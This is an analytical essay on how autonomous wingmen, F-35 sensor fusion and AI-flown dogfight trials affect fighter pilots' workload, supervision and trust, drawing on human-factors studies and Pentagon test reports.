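Even if autonomous wingmen free some of a pilot's attention, air forces may use it to demand more of the pilot. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, has popularized what he calls the law of stretched systems, which he credits to Larry Hirschhorn. It holds that organizations run every system at the limit of its capacity and use any improvement to do more or to work faster. Similarly, Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner wrote in their history of the 1991 Gulf War that forces had equipment meant to ease the operators' burden, but used it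 to demand more of them.

The law is better described as a generalization from cases, and it would be hard to say in advance what would count as a counterexample. But fighter aviation supplies some good cases. The designers of the F-15 dropped the F-4's second seat once better cockpits had lightened the work, and the proposed number of wingmen per pilot has kept rising.

In the earlier algebra, *n* wingmen take up *nc* of the pilot's attention. If better software halves *c* and *n* stays the same, the pilot gets relief. But planners who want mass have a strong reason to double *n*, which would leave the pilot as busy as before.

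Using pilots' spare time to add more wingmen needn't be a mistake, since the extra weapons may be worth a fully occupied pilot. But it means that future pilots' workload depends on commanders as well as on software. It also removes the spare capacity that Bainbridge thought a person needed to take over from automation. A pilot who has time to handle one failure while supervising four wingmen may not have it while supervising eight.

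### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

To test whether these effects held generally, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if it took over more of a given stage of work or extended to later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

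They expected what they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should help while it works and hurt more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later summed up the result as support for this trade-off. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

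The strength of the support varied considerably. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one ranking follows another on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Outcome as automation increased | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

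The workload result is the weakest of the four, and it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Workload fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments, showed no relation in four and rose in two. So even when nothing goes wrong, the evidence that automation improves routine performance is much better than the evidence that it reduces workload. Tau also measures only the direction of an effect, so it can't show whether workload fell by two points on a questionnaire or by twenty.

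The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments measured it. If the pattern is real, it matters for the choice of what to automate in a fighter. Sensor fusion mostly helps the pilot interpret information, while a CCA that picks its own tactics is choosing actions.

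In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those recruited military personnel for a task outside their expertise. In these four they found little sign of the trade-off. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions. For air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference to any measure. In one of the two experiments on uncrewed aircraft, more automation was associated with worse routine performance.

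This is a fair complaint about how widely the meta-analysis applies, but it doesn't show that experts are immune. Of the four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured either workload or recovery from a failure, and one null result can't settle the question for professionals in general.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that degrees of automation are a useful idea for designers. They cited a US aviation working group, which reported that several airlines had taught pilots a fixed scale of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that didn't fit the scale. A pilot might well do the same with CCAs, letting one search for targets on its own while closely controlling another.

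The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of computer help (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning also didn't find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

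Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test. Their best point is that a valve failed to close in the simulator, but the computer that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. Good guidance ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the result is little evidence of what they do when the guidance itself is wrong.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference, and it didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues still considered it an open question whether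 the effect holds in complex real work.

Researchers have since debated what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. In real accidents, the automation may work as designed but act on bad sensor data. Similarly, a wingman may chase a decoy even though its software is working correctly, and the pilot still has to deal with the exception.

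In published commentaries, other researchers largely welcomed the wider definition but did not agree on whether experts suffer the lumberjack effect. Earlier findings on drivers' workload are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that supervising a partly automated car disturbed drivers' workload, and others found it about as demanding as driving by hand.

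Fighter pilots are trained, like the nuclear crews, which is a reason to expect less harm than the students suffered. But a nuclear crew shares the work among several people, whereas the pilot of an F-22 is alone and may have a minute to respond. It seems unwise to apply either result to CCAs with much confidence.

### What wingman data could confirm or refute

These mechanisms give several predictions that could be tested with pilots. One is that good autonomous wingmen will lower a pilot's average workload compared with flying the same mission without them. The mission must stay the same because an air force that uses the pilot's spare attention to add targets or wingmen will hide the relief. If workload is no lower even when the mission is fixed and nothing fails, the case for relief is weak under the conditions that favor it most.

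Wiener's observation implies that peak workload will rise even if average workload falls. A NASA-TLX rating at the end of a mission is a poor test of this because the pilot has to cover both a quiet patrol and a frantic minute with one set of answers. Researchers could test it better by recording heartbeat intervals throughout the mission, or by stopping the simulation to collect ratings for each phase. If the busiest minute were no busier with wingmen than without, "clumsy automation" would be a poor description of CCAs.

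The out-of-the-loop and complacency experiments predict that pilots will recover more slowly from exceptions, especially after the wingman has performed steadily for a long time. To test this, researchers could measure the time from the wingman's error to the pilot's first useful action, and compare it with the time the same pilot takes when doing that part of the job personally. If pilots recovered just as fast when supervising, that would strengthen Jamieson and Skraaning's case that experts escape the trade-off.

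The timing and number of failures would strongly affect the results of such a test. People often miss the first failure of an automatic system and do better on later ones because they have learned to expect them. A simulator session with a failure every few minutes would therefore make pilots look more alert than they would be on a real mission, where the wingman might fail once, an hour after take-off.

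## What sensor fusion did to workload in fifth-generation cockpits

Air forces have already automated much of the interpretation that Houck and colleagues found demanding in the F-15C. The F-22, in service since 2005, and the F-35, in service since 2015, are fifth-generation fighters, stealthy single-seat aircraft with sensor fusion. Their designers promised much the same thing that advocates of autonomous wingmen promise now. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes Lockheed Martin's guiding idea as "returning the pilot to the role of tactician".

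That makes these two fighters the nearest precedent for CCAs. The F-35 is more useful because its engineers and testers have published a good deal about how its fusion works and how it fails.

### From detection to symbol

The F-35 gathers information with a radar, an infrared targeting camera, six more infrared cameras that together cover every direction, receivers for enemy radar signals, and a radio system that can identify other aircraft electronically. It also receives reports from many other kinds of aircraft over a datalink called Link 16, and detailed tracks from the other F-35s in its group over a newer link called MADL.

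No single sensor provides all the information a pilot needs about another aircraft. An infrared camera can find the direction of a hot object, but the pilot needs radar to measure its distance. A receiver can recognize an enemy radar by its signal, which helps identify the aircraft carrying it.

When a new report arrives, the software tests whether it fits an object that the aircraft is already tracking. It updates that track if the report fits, and otherwise may start a new one. Lemons and colleagues call this step data association. The software then estimates the object's position and velocity and how accurate those estimates are. It also estimates which side the object is on and what type it is, and reports a confidence level. The pilot can set rules in advance for how much evidence an identification requires.

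About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and looks for missing information, such as a contact's type. It assigns a sensor to fill each gap and reserves some sensor time for finding new objects. In SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*, Michael Skaff, a cockpit designer at Lockheed, gave two examples in which the pilot does nothing. When an infrared camera finds an object, the software points the radar along the same line to measure the distance. When an object leaves the radar's field of view, the cameras keep tracking it until the radar can detect it again.

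Finally, the track appears as a symbol on a large touchscreen or on the helmet visor. The first main display had such low contrast and resolution that pilots struggled to read the symbols, and the programme replaced it during development.

### The work that fusion removes

Skaff (2013) compared fusion with two earlier approaches. In the older one, a second crew member, the weapon systems officer, combined the sensors' reports mentally. Experienced officers did this extremely well, but gaining that experience took hundreds of hours, and learning to work well with a pilot took longer. Many later fourth-generation fighters, the generation of the F-15, F-16 and F/A-18, put reports from different sources on a single display. The crew no longer had to look around the cockpit for them, but the screen was cluttered because it showed everything from every sensor and datalink. Fusion is meant to show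 one symbol for each object.

Fusion also takes over most of the radar operation. Lemons and colleagues recall that pilots used to spend "precious minutes" setting up scans and adjusting the radar's tilt, gain and refresh rate while watching several displays. An intercept may last only about four minutes, so saving even one minute would be a lot.

Sensor fusion is better than the clumsy automation that Wiener saw in airliners because it removes work during the intercept as well as on patrol, but much of the remaining work also comes during the intercept. The last column of this table is based on how fusion works, not on measurements of how long pilots took.

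| Job | Before fusion | With fusion | What the pilot still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing the sensors | The pilot sets each scan by hand | Software assigns the sensors | Notice when its priorities don't suit the plan |
| Matching contacts | The pilot compares displays and radio calls | Software builds one track per object | Spot false and duplicate tracks |
| Identifying contacts | The pilot weighs the clues | Software gives a type and a confidence | Decide whether that is enough to act on |
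| Reading the displays | The pilot looks from one to another | One screen shows the combined picture | Choose what to show and what to hide |
| Sharing the picture | The pilot describes contacts by radio | Datalinks send the tracks | Check that others see the same thing, especially in older aircraft |

The pilot now does less searching and more judging, and judging a track may be harder for someone who didn't build it. An F-15C pilot who had watched a weak radar contact come and go knew it was weak. An F-35 pilot sees a tidy symbol and has to look for information about its quality. That difficulty would resemble the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris found, although their volunteers were navigating rather than reading a tactical display.

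### One aircraft shown as two

A duplicate track is the easiest fusion fault to understand. This simplified example uses invented numbers and a standard statistical test.

An F-35's radar measures an enemy's position along its flight path with a typical error of 0.3 nautical miles. A second F-35 reports the same enemy one mile further back, with a typical error of 0.4 miles. The typical gap between two such measurements of one aircraft is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 miles. Suppose the software merges any two reports within three times that distance, or 1.5 miles, of each other. These two are one mile apart, so the pilot sees one symbol. The software averages the positions, giving more weight to the better measurement. The result lies 0.36 miles from the first F-35's estimate and has a typical error of 0.24 miles, smaller than that of either aircraft alone.

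Now suppose the second F-35's report is ten seconds old but has the wrong time attached, so the software treats it as current. At 540 knots the enemy covers 1.5 miles in ten seconds, and the two reported positions are now 2.5 miles apart. That is too far for the software to merge them, so it starts a second track, and the pilot sees two enemy fighters, one behind the other.

The pilot may suspect that both symbols represent one aircraft, because they have the same speed and heading and the gap between them never changes. But two real fighters in formation would look the same. The pilot can check which sensors produced each track or ask the other pilot. If that takes ten seconds, the two sides will be more than three miles closer. A pilot who doesn't check may waste a missile on an aircraft that isn't there.

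If the software merged all contacts within three miles of each other, the duplicate would disappear, but two real fighters flying two miles apart could appear as one. Missing an enemy aircraft is usually worse than showing one twice, so a careful designer will accept some duplicates and leave the pilot to sort them out.

Sharing data between aircraft makes fusion harder. Lemons and colleagues describe the amount and detail of the information arriving over MADL as one of the largest challenges in designing the fusion software, which had to ensure that each displayed track was real and appeared only once.

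### False tracks, clutter and resets

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has tracked the F-35's problems for years. Its reports are better evidence than the manufacturer's descriptions, but they focus on faults and seldom show how much of the pilot's attention a fault takes up.

The first concerns were about the cockpit more than fusion. *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation (OUE)* (Gilmore, 2013) assessed whether early F-35As with no combat capability could train experienced pilots on a very basic syllabus. Four student pilots completed it. But according to the public broadcaster KPBS, the evaluators warned that unless the problems with the pilot's controls and displays were corrected, they had "no confidence that the pilot can perform critical tasks safely". The evaluation did not test fusion, because few of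 the sensors and other mission systems worked yet.

In its next annual report, DOT&E found deficiencies in fusion, radar and electronic warfare in the new Block 2B software. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, quoted that finding and complained that some fixes to the pilot's helmet either lacked realistic testing or "impose a higher pilot work load".

In 2014 Michael Gilmore, director of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), still considered the F-35's sensor fusion deficient, within one aircraft and between aircraft. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes his finding that the all-round infrared cameras produced many false alarms and false target tracks, even with later software. He also saw steady improvement.

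In early 2017, test pilots were still seeing duplicates because fusion had failed to merge reports from different instruments, according to POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble*. Several also called the helmet display "operationally unusable and potentially unsafe" because its symbols covered targets on the ground. During missile tests, the symbols blocked their view of the target aircraft. So even accurate information can add to a pilot's workload if it hides what the pilot needs to see.

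Lockheed concentrated on reducing display clutter in the last software versions of the main development phase, which ended in 2018. That September, Aviation Today (2018) reported that fusion had had a rocky start but that the company and the military were now happy with it. Fusion probably did improve, but it is hard to tell by how much because Lemons and colleagues give no rate of false or duplicate tracks from before or after the work.

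Pilots also couldn't always check the aircraft's data easily. In its report for 2017, DOT&E described weapons tests in which pilots couldn't confirm the coordinates that the aircraft had sent to a guided bomb. Testers often had to pause while developers produced and tested corrections, so the developers presumably fixed at least some of these faults. Until they did, a pilot had to trust the coordinates or check them another way.

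More recent complaints are mostly about software stability. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* counted 871 open deficiencies of all kinds in October 2020, about as many as when development ended. DOT&E's latest annual assessment, *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, warned that pilots may have to reset unstable mission systems in flight, with potentially severe consequences in combat. Testers also wrote 17 new deficiency reports on the software version they were testing, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, though the newest release was more stable.

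Nobody knows how often F-35 pilots have to reset the systems, because the maintenance software can't log resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing. A reset is clearly an exception, and the pilot has to manage without the system until it restarts. Any estimate of the workload that fusion saves should subtract this work, but the figures needed are missing.

### Workload claims and workload scores

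People who built or fly the F-35 say fusion reduced pilots' workload. Skaff credited it with producing "a manageable cockpit workload". SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* says pilots will have "information dominance" instead of information overload. Tony Wilson, Lockheed's chief of fighter flight operations, said in The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* that fusion reduces workload and that the resulting "spare capacity" makes pilots more likely to survive.

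Pilots who have flown both generations would probably notice a large difference in workload, so their testimony deserves some weight. One is Scott McLaren, a test pilot who flew the F-16 in combat before moving to the F-35. Defense.info's *Scott “Shark” McLaren on F-35 Sensor Fusion* presents fusion as working well inside the F-35 but still at an early stage across the wider force. But these pilots compare from memory, they had more experience by the time they flew the second aircraft, and Wilson works for its manufacturer. None of their accounts includes a workload score.

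However, Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, reported in December 2025, also without giving measurements, that pilots of fifth-generation aircraft can suffer "helmet fire", or being overwhelmed by incoming data.

DOT&E did measure workload in its main operational test of the F-35, which ran from January 2018 to September 2023 and included 89 mission trials in the air and 64 in a simulator. After a trial, pilots rated both their average and their peak workload on a scale from 1 (nothing to do) to 7 (overloaded) (DOT&E, 2024). The best score is 4, which means "busy", because people also perform worse when they have too little to do. The separate peak rating can capture a brief overload that a single rating for the whole mission could hide.

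Pilots returned about 600 workload ratings, nearly nine for every ten times a pilot flew in a surveyed trial. After the simulator missions, they also rated how well the F-35 kept them aware of friendly and enemy aircraft and helped them sort targets. Those answers might show whether duplicate tracks were still a problem for pilots.

The scores are not public. POGO obtained a redacted version of the report under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024). That version gives the number of responses but not the ratings. Schmidt (2024), then DOT&E's director, summarized the test for Congress without mentioning workload.

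During the flights, computers added simulated enemy missiles to the pilot's displays and tracked them perfectly, and could even show a radar track while the real radar was on standby. DOT&E thought this very probably gave pilots much better missile warnings than they would get in combat. Pilots with less reason to doubt their displays have less to check, so their workload ratings may be too low.

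A score for the F-35 alone also couldn't show that fusion had reduced workload. That would require pilots of older fighters to fly the same missions and rate their workload on the same scale. DOT&E planned 18 trials in which F-16s and F/A-18s would fly matching missions, with the F-16s fighting off the defences and the F/A-18s bombing the targets. In May 2018 it cut these to two because of cost, schedule and operational impacts, and those two didn't produce good enough data for a comparison.

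Testers compared the F-35 with the A-10, an attack aircraft, but on missions such as supporting ground troops and rescuing aircrew, where fusion matters less than in air combat. Mansikka and Virtanen collected ratings from F/A-18 pilots, but these can't provide the missing comparison because they are on the NASA-TLX workload scale and come from different missions.

Fusion probably removed a lot of work, since pilots no longer perform some tasks at all. But neither the testimony nor the public part of the test shows how much their total workload fell.

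### Where the saved attention went

If fusion did leave pilots with spare attention, air forces had uses for it from the start. Lemons and colleagues explain that the F-35 had to replace a range of fighter and attack aircraft. DOT&E tested the single-seat jet in escorting bombers, destroying air defences, bombing, stopping aircraft and cruise missiles, supporting ground troops, directing other aircraft's attacks, rescue, reconnaissance and attacking ships.

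This fits the law of stretched systems but doesn't prove that new duties used up the saved attention. Older fighters also had several roles, and no pilot performs all these missions on one flight. Proof would require comparing what pilots do on similar missions in both generations.

DOT&E's complaint about strike coordination and reconnaissance is more revealing. In this mission, a pilot searches an area, identifies targets, ranks them and assigns them to other aircraft. A mobile missile battery might come first, then artillery, then armoured vehicles. This is very close to a battle manager's job, although the aircraft receiving the assignments have human pilots.

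DOT&E found that the F-35 had no suitable way to catalogue targets, which "contributed to high pilot workload". Pilots could mark a point on the map or add a target to the list for their own weapons, but they couldn't keep one complete list with editable notes. Fusion had organized the information about the enemy, but many pilots organized their decisions about what to do with it in a handwritten list on a pad strapped to the leg. DOT&E's finding comes from only six trials, with no other aircraft for comparison, and better software could probably solve the problem.

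Directing other aircraft's attacks on ground targets is similar to commanding autonomous wingmen. In eight trials, F-35 pilots in this role had to keep jets and helicopters apart as they came and went, make sure each crew had found the right target and assess the damage afterwards. DOT&E judged that success in the role depends more on coordinating the mission than on the F-35's own ability to find and hit targets. Fusion helps less with coordination, and a pilot with wingmen would have more of it to do.

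### How far the precedent applies to wingmen

Fusion could make autonomous wingmen easier to manage. If a CCA's sensor reports go straight into the fighter's fusion software, the pilot may see a more accurate track instead of having to reconcile another source. This would partly address Cropsey's warning that pilots could drown in data.

More sources also create more chances for error. Suppose ten enemy aircraft are in view, and each friendly aircraft sharing data has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of creating a duplicate of any one of them. With three other F-35s sharing, the pilot would see an average of 0.6 duplicates. Adding four CCAs would raise the average to 1.4. Fusion that works well among four fighters may therefore need improvement before it can handle eight aircraft.

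Even perfect fusion would combine only the wingmen's reports. It can turn ten sensors' detections of one enemy into a single symbol, but it can't do the same for ten wingmen, because each has its own position, fuel, weapons and task. A pilot might command them as a group for a while, but not once one is low on fuel and another is under attack.

In the invented ten-minute fight, two wingmen that each needed 70 seconds of attention raised the pilot's total from 360 seconds to 420. If 30 of each wingman's 70 seconds went on reading its reports, and fusion cut that to 10, the total would fall to 380. If fusion removed all the reading, the total would fall to 360, the same as flying alone. To reduce it further, the wingmen would have to be easier to command or take on more of the pilot's work.

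Errors also have different consequences when a wingman acts on them. A false track on a screen takes some of the pilot's attention, but the pilot can ignore it once they recognize it. A wingman that chases the same track uses fuel, may reveal its position and leaves its sector unguarded, and calling it back doesn't undo any of this. In Lockheed's flight tests with AI-flown L-29 jets, the AI had to act on sensor data that could contain errors and noise, the company's Miguel Morales told Aerospace Testing International. He added that future missions might require sacrificing some aircraft for the sake of the whole. Pilots don't have to make that kind of decision when they manage sensors.

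The article also credits the programme's 2023 trials with showing that AI could reduce fighter pilots' workload. However, a scripted virtual fighter played the battle manager in those trials, so no human was doing the job that AI was said to make easier. A person took that role in the 2024 test, but Lockheed deliberately limited the instructions to single commands. Its programme manager, Gabe Beard, said "we are currently crawling" in how people send commands to the AI.

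The first pilots to command CCAs will fly the F-22, whose sensors and displays differ from the F-35's, so even the evidence on fusion may not fully apply to them. An F-35 pilot who resets the mission systems after a failure temporarily loses part of the tactical picture. In either aircraft, a pilot with four wingmen in the air would also have to find out what each of them had done during the outage.

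## Watching an AI fly the pilot's own aircraft

An AI in the cockpit relieves the pilot only if supervising it takes less attention than flying by hand. ACE let researchers study that supervision in real jets, with pilots who had a second task to do while the AI fought. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer with a doctorate from the University of Iowa, expected the pilot to become a "fighter manager". In Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, he spoke of "ideally freeing up the pilot to perform other human-oriented tasks".

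### A jet with a hidden pilot

Much of this research comes from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which put sensors in the cockpit of a two-seat L-29 jet trainer. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes how a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed. To the evaluation pilot in the back, the AI seemed to be flying.

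Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, because a hidden person plays the part of the machine. It let the researchers study how pilots behave aboard an AI-flown jet before any AI was ready to fly one. The hard turns were real, unlike those in a simulator. But the evaluators presumably knew that the person in the front seat would refuse a suicidal command, so they had less reason to worry than a pilot alone with the software.

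During the dogfight the evaluator also worked on a battle-management task. Javorsek (2022) explained in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* that this was meant to split the pilot's attention between a mission commander's job and a semi-automated dogfight, while an eye tracker on the helmet measured how the pilot divided it. The researchers also recorded physiological signals and each time the evaluator took control from the AI. The average time between these takeovers, called time per disengagement, became one of the programme's main measures. It is modelled on the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report.

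### Nine pilots in live dogfights

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied nine evaluation pilots from the Air Force's Test Pilot School in nine staged dogfights in the air. The pilots did a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent that flew their own aircraft. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload in real time and scored their performance on the mission task.

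The researchers identified three possible signs of trust: how often the pilot disengaged the AI, how much the pilot looked up to check it, and the pilot's mental workload. To validate these measures, they used trust ratings that the pilots gave afterwards, the method most earlier research on trust in automation had relied on.

The cross-check ratio compares the time a pilot spends checking on the AI with the time spent on the mission task, but it doesn't show how long the AI goes unwatched at a stretch. Suppose that in a 60-second dogfight the pilot spends 20 seconds looking outside at the fight and 40 on the mission task, a ratio of one to two. If the pilot looks up ten times for two seconds each, the AI is unwatched for about four seconds at a time. A single 20-second look gives the same ratio but could leave the AI unwatched for 40 seconds. A pilot who looks up often is much more likely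 to catch a mistake in time, although switching so often probably makes the mission task harder.

The AI had control in all nine fights, so they show how pilots supervise an AI but not whether supervising is easier than flying. Nine pilots is also a very small sample. If one pilot in five checked the AI in some unusual way, a random group of nine would include no such pilot about 13 per cent of the time. These nine were hardly random, since the school trains people to evaluate aircraft for a living.

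### When trust is misplaced

A pilot who rarely looks up may be right to trust the AI or may be complacent. Highland and colleagues acknowledged that their measures couldn't yet separate appropriate trust from too much or too little. To do that, researchers also need to know how good the AI is.

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), Glenn Taylor of SoarTech, the contractor for ACE's trust research, defines the difference by comparing three probabilities: the AI's real chance of succeeding at a task, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of succeeding by hand. He took this method from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. The numbers in this table are invented.

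| Pilot's estimate of the AI's chance | Pilot's own chance | AI's real chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 50% | Over-trust: the pilot should take over but doesn't |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | Under-trust: the pilot takes over but shouldn't |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | Neither: the pilot overrates the AI but is right to rely on it |

The definition is clear, but it leaves out why the pilot hands over the flying. Suppose the AI would win 65 per cent of such fights and the pilot 70 per cent. A pilot who puts the AI's chance at 80 per cent and leaves it in control is over-trusting it. The decision may still be a good one if the pilot uses the time to save two other aircraft. But the pilot would be lowering their own chance of winning by five percentage points, which is a lot to ask of someone who is in the aircraft.

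Trust also changes with experience. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 to trace how people's trust in an autonomous aircraft formed, lasted or declined. Measurements from a pilot's first few flights with an AI may therefore poorly predict how closely that pilot will watch it a year later.

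### What a glance can mean

Gaze is an appealing measure of trust because a busy pilot who keeps checking the AI gives up time on the other task, and so presumably has a reason to look.

But distrust is only one possible reason. Some evaluators may have watched because they had never seen an AI dogfight and found it interesting. Others may have watched out of duty, since Highland and colleagues had asked the pilots to monitor the AI, and a conscientious test pilot would do so however much they trusted it. A pilot may also look outside because the mission task needs little attention at that moment.

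When the pilot doesn't glance at what the AI is doing, the reason is just as hard to interpret. The pilot may trust the AI, or may be so absorbed in the mission task that they have forgotten about it. In the second case, anyone relying on the gaze data would mistake overload for confidence. A pilot can also follow a dogfight partly by feel, because the force of a turn gives some idea of what the aircraft is doing. Measuring gaze alone will then underestimate how much attention the AI takes.

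Counting disengagements has a similar weakness. SoarTech wanted pilots to take control when the AI did something wrong and, just as importantly, to leave it alone when it flew better than they did, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). A low count could mean either that the pilot had no reason to intervene or that the pilot failed to notice one.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by varying how well the AI flies while keeping the mission task the same. If pilots watch a poor AI much more than a good one, their gaze probably reflects trust. If they watch both equally, duty or habit is a better explanation. Researchers could also add work to the mission task and see whether pilots stop checking the AI, since a pilot who distrusts it should be reluctant to stop.

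### Which parts of a fight leave room for other work

Colton Thompson's master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (2022), examines workload rather than trust, specifically how a pilot's workload responds to the different phases of air combat manoeuvring while an AI flies the aircraft. Thomas Schnell, who also worked on the study of nine pilots, supervised the thesis.

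Thompson considered two groups of causes. The first comes from the fight itself, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. The second comes from the cockpit, such as how many tasks the pilot has and the information on the displays. The distinction is useful because engineers can change the cockpit but have little control over the enemy's movements.

The premise of the thesis is that a pilot can take on a second or third task only when workload is at a suitable level. In a dogfight, workload may change within seconds. If an opponent gets behind the jet, for example, the pilot will probably want to watch the AI's escape, and a request to choose targets for the rest of the formation would come at a bad moment. The same request might be easy to handle 20 seconds later. This is Wiener's clumsy automation over a shorter timescale, with workload peaks coming seconds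 apart instead of at the end of a long cruise.

Those peaks are difficult to identify from body signals, because the hard turns that raise the heart rate tend to come at tense moments in the fight. Thompson's list of causes shows what else researchers need to record. If workload rises at close range even in gentle turns, physical strain can't be the whole explanation.

Automating a small part of the fight may avoid some of this supervision. In November 2017 the Test Pilot School flew a system called Death Claw, which took over the last part of aiming the gun at a ground target. Javorsek called this a difficult task with a high workload, and reported much better performance and favourable comments from every pilot. The system has control only briefly, and the pilot can see at once whether the sight is on the target, so it needs little supervision. The pilots' comments don't measure workload,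 but the system plausibly saved more work than it added.

### Steering attention between the AI and the mission

If pilots check the AI at the wrong times, a display could tell them when to look. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an "attention calibration system." Calibrating attention means giving the AI as much attention as the situation requires, so that the pilot keeps the flight safe without neglecting other work.

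The participants flew through live combat manoeuvres in which an AI appeared to control the aircraft. During the manoeuvres, they did non-flying tasks related to the fight, both with and without the system. Smith and Schnell measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

This is the most direct evidence from ACE that good design can reduce the work of supervising an AI. Workload fell while performance rose, so the pilots hadn't stopped trying. In the earlier algebra, the system seems to have reduced *s*, the attention spent on supervision. But the comparison is between two versions of an AI-flown cockpit, so it doesn't show whether supervising the AI takes less attention than flying by hand. If supervision took 60 seconds of attention without the system and 40 with it, a pilot who needed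 only 30 to manoeuvre by hand would still have more work with the AI flying.

The rise in trust is good only if the AI was reliable enough to justify it. A display that merely led pilots to stop checking the AI would also raise trust, lower workload and leave more time for other tasks. With a good display, pilots still catch the AI's mistakes.

SoarTech's work is a more concrete example of what such displays might contain. Taylor's team built a dogfight in virtual reality and put three cues on a simulated helmet display. The first showed whether the AI judged the aircraft to be attacking, defending or neutral, and which way this was changing. The second estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and force of the AI's next turn, with a voice alert for the hardest turns.

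Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. That preference fits Okamura and Yamada's advice to show a cue only when trust needs correcting. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would be useful only if it was reliable. The turn warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it, but the team expected it to matter more in a real aircraft. A pilot reading a screen would want notice before the jet turned hard.

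These cues also give pilots more to read. The AI reassessed the fight several times a second, so the team had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Taylor also warned that a bad display could make pilots distrust an AI that was flying well. Sometimes, though, pilots should trust the AI less, and a good display has to make that clear.

Engineers can also reduce the need for supervision with run time assurance, software that checks the AI's commands and blocks or changes unsafe ones. If it reliably prevents collisions, the person on board has one less thing to watch for. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues included run time assurance in a flight-simulator study of 27 people, who each played an operator with no pilot training aboard an AI-flown reconnaissance aircraft.

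### The X-62A and the switch nobody used

The AI flew the X-62A itself. It first fought a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023, according to Aerospace America. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots on board never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

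That is good evidence that the AI flew safely. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered those last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and no sensible safety pilot would have let a serious error pass. It is weaker evidence of how well the AI fought. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds.

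A perfect record over a few flights also doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate. Even if all 21 test flights had included dogfights, an AI that needed rescuing on one flight in eight would have had about a 6 per cent chance of completing them without a disengagement. The flights also didn't all test the same AI, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the course of them.

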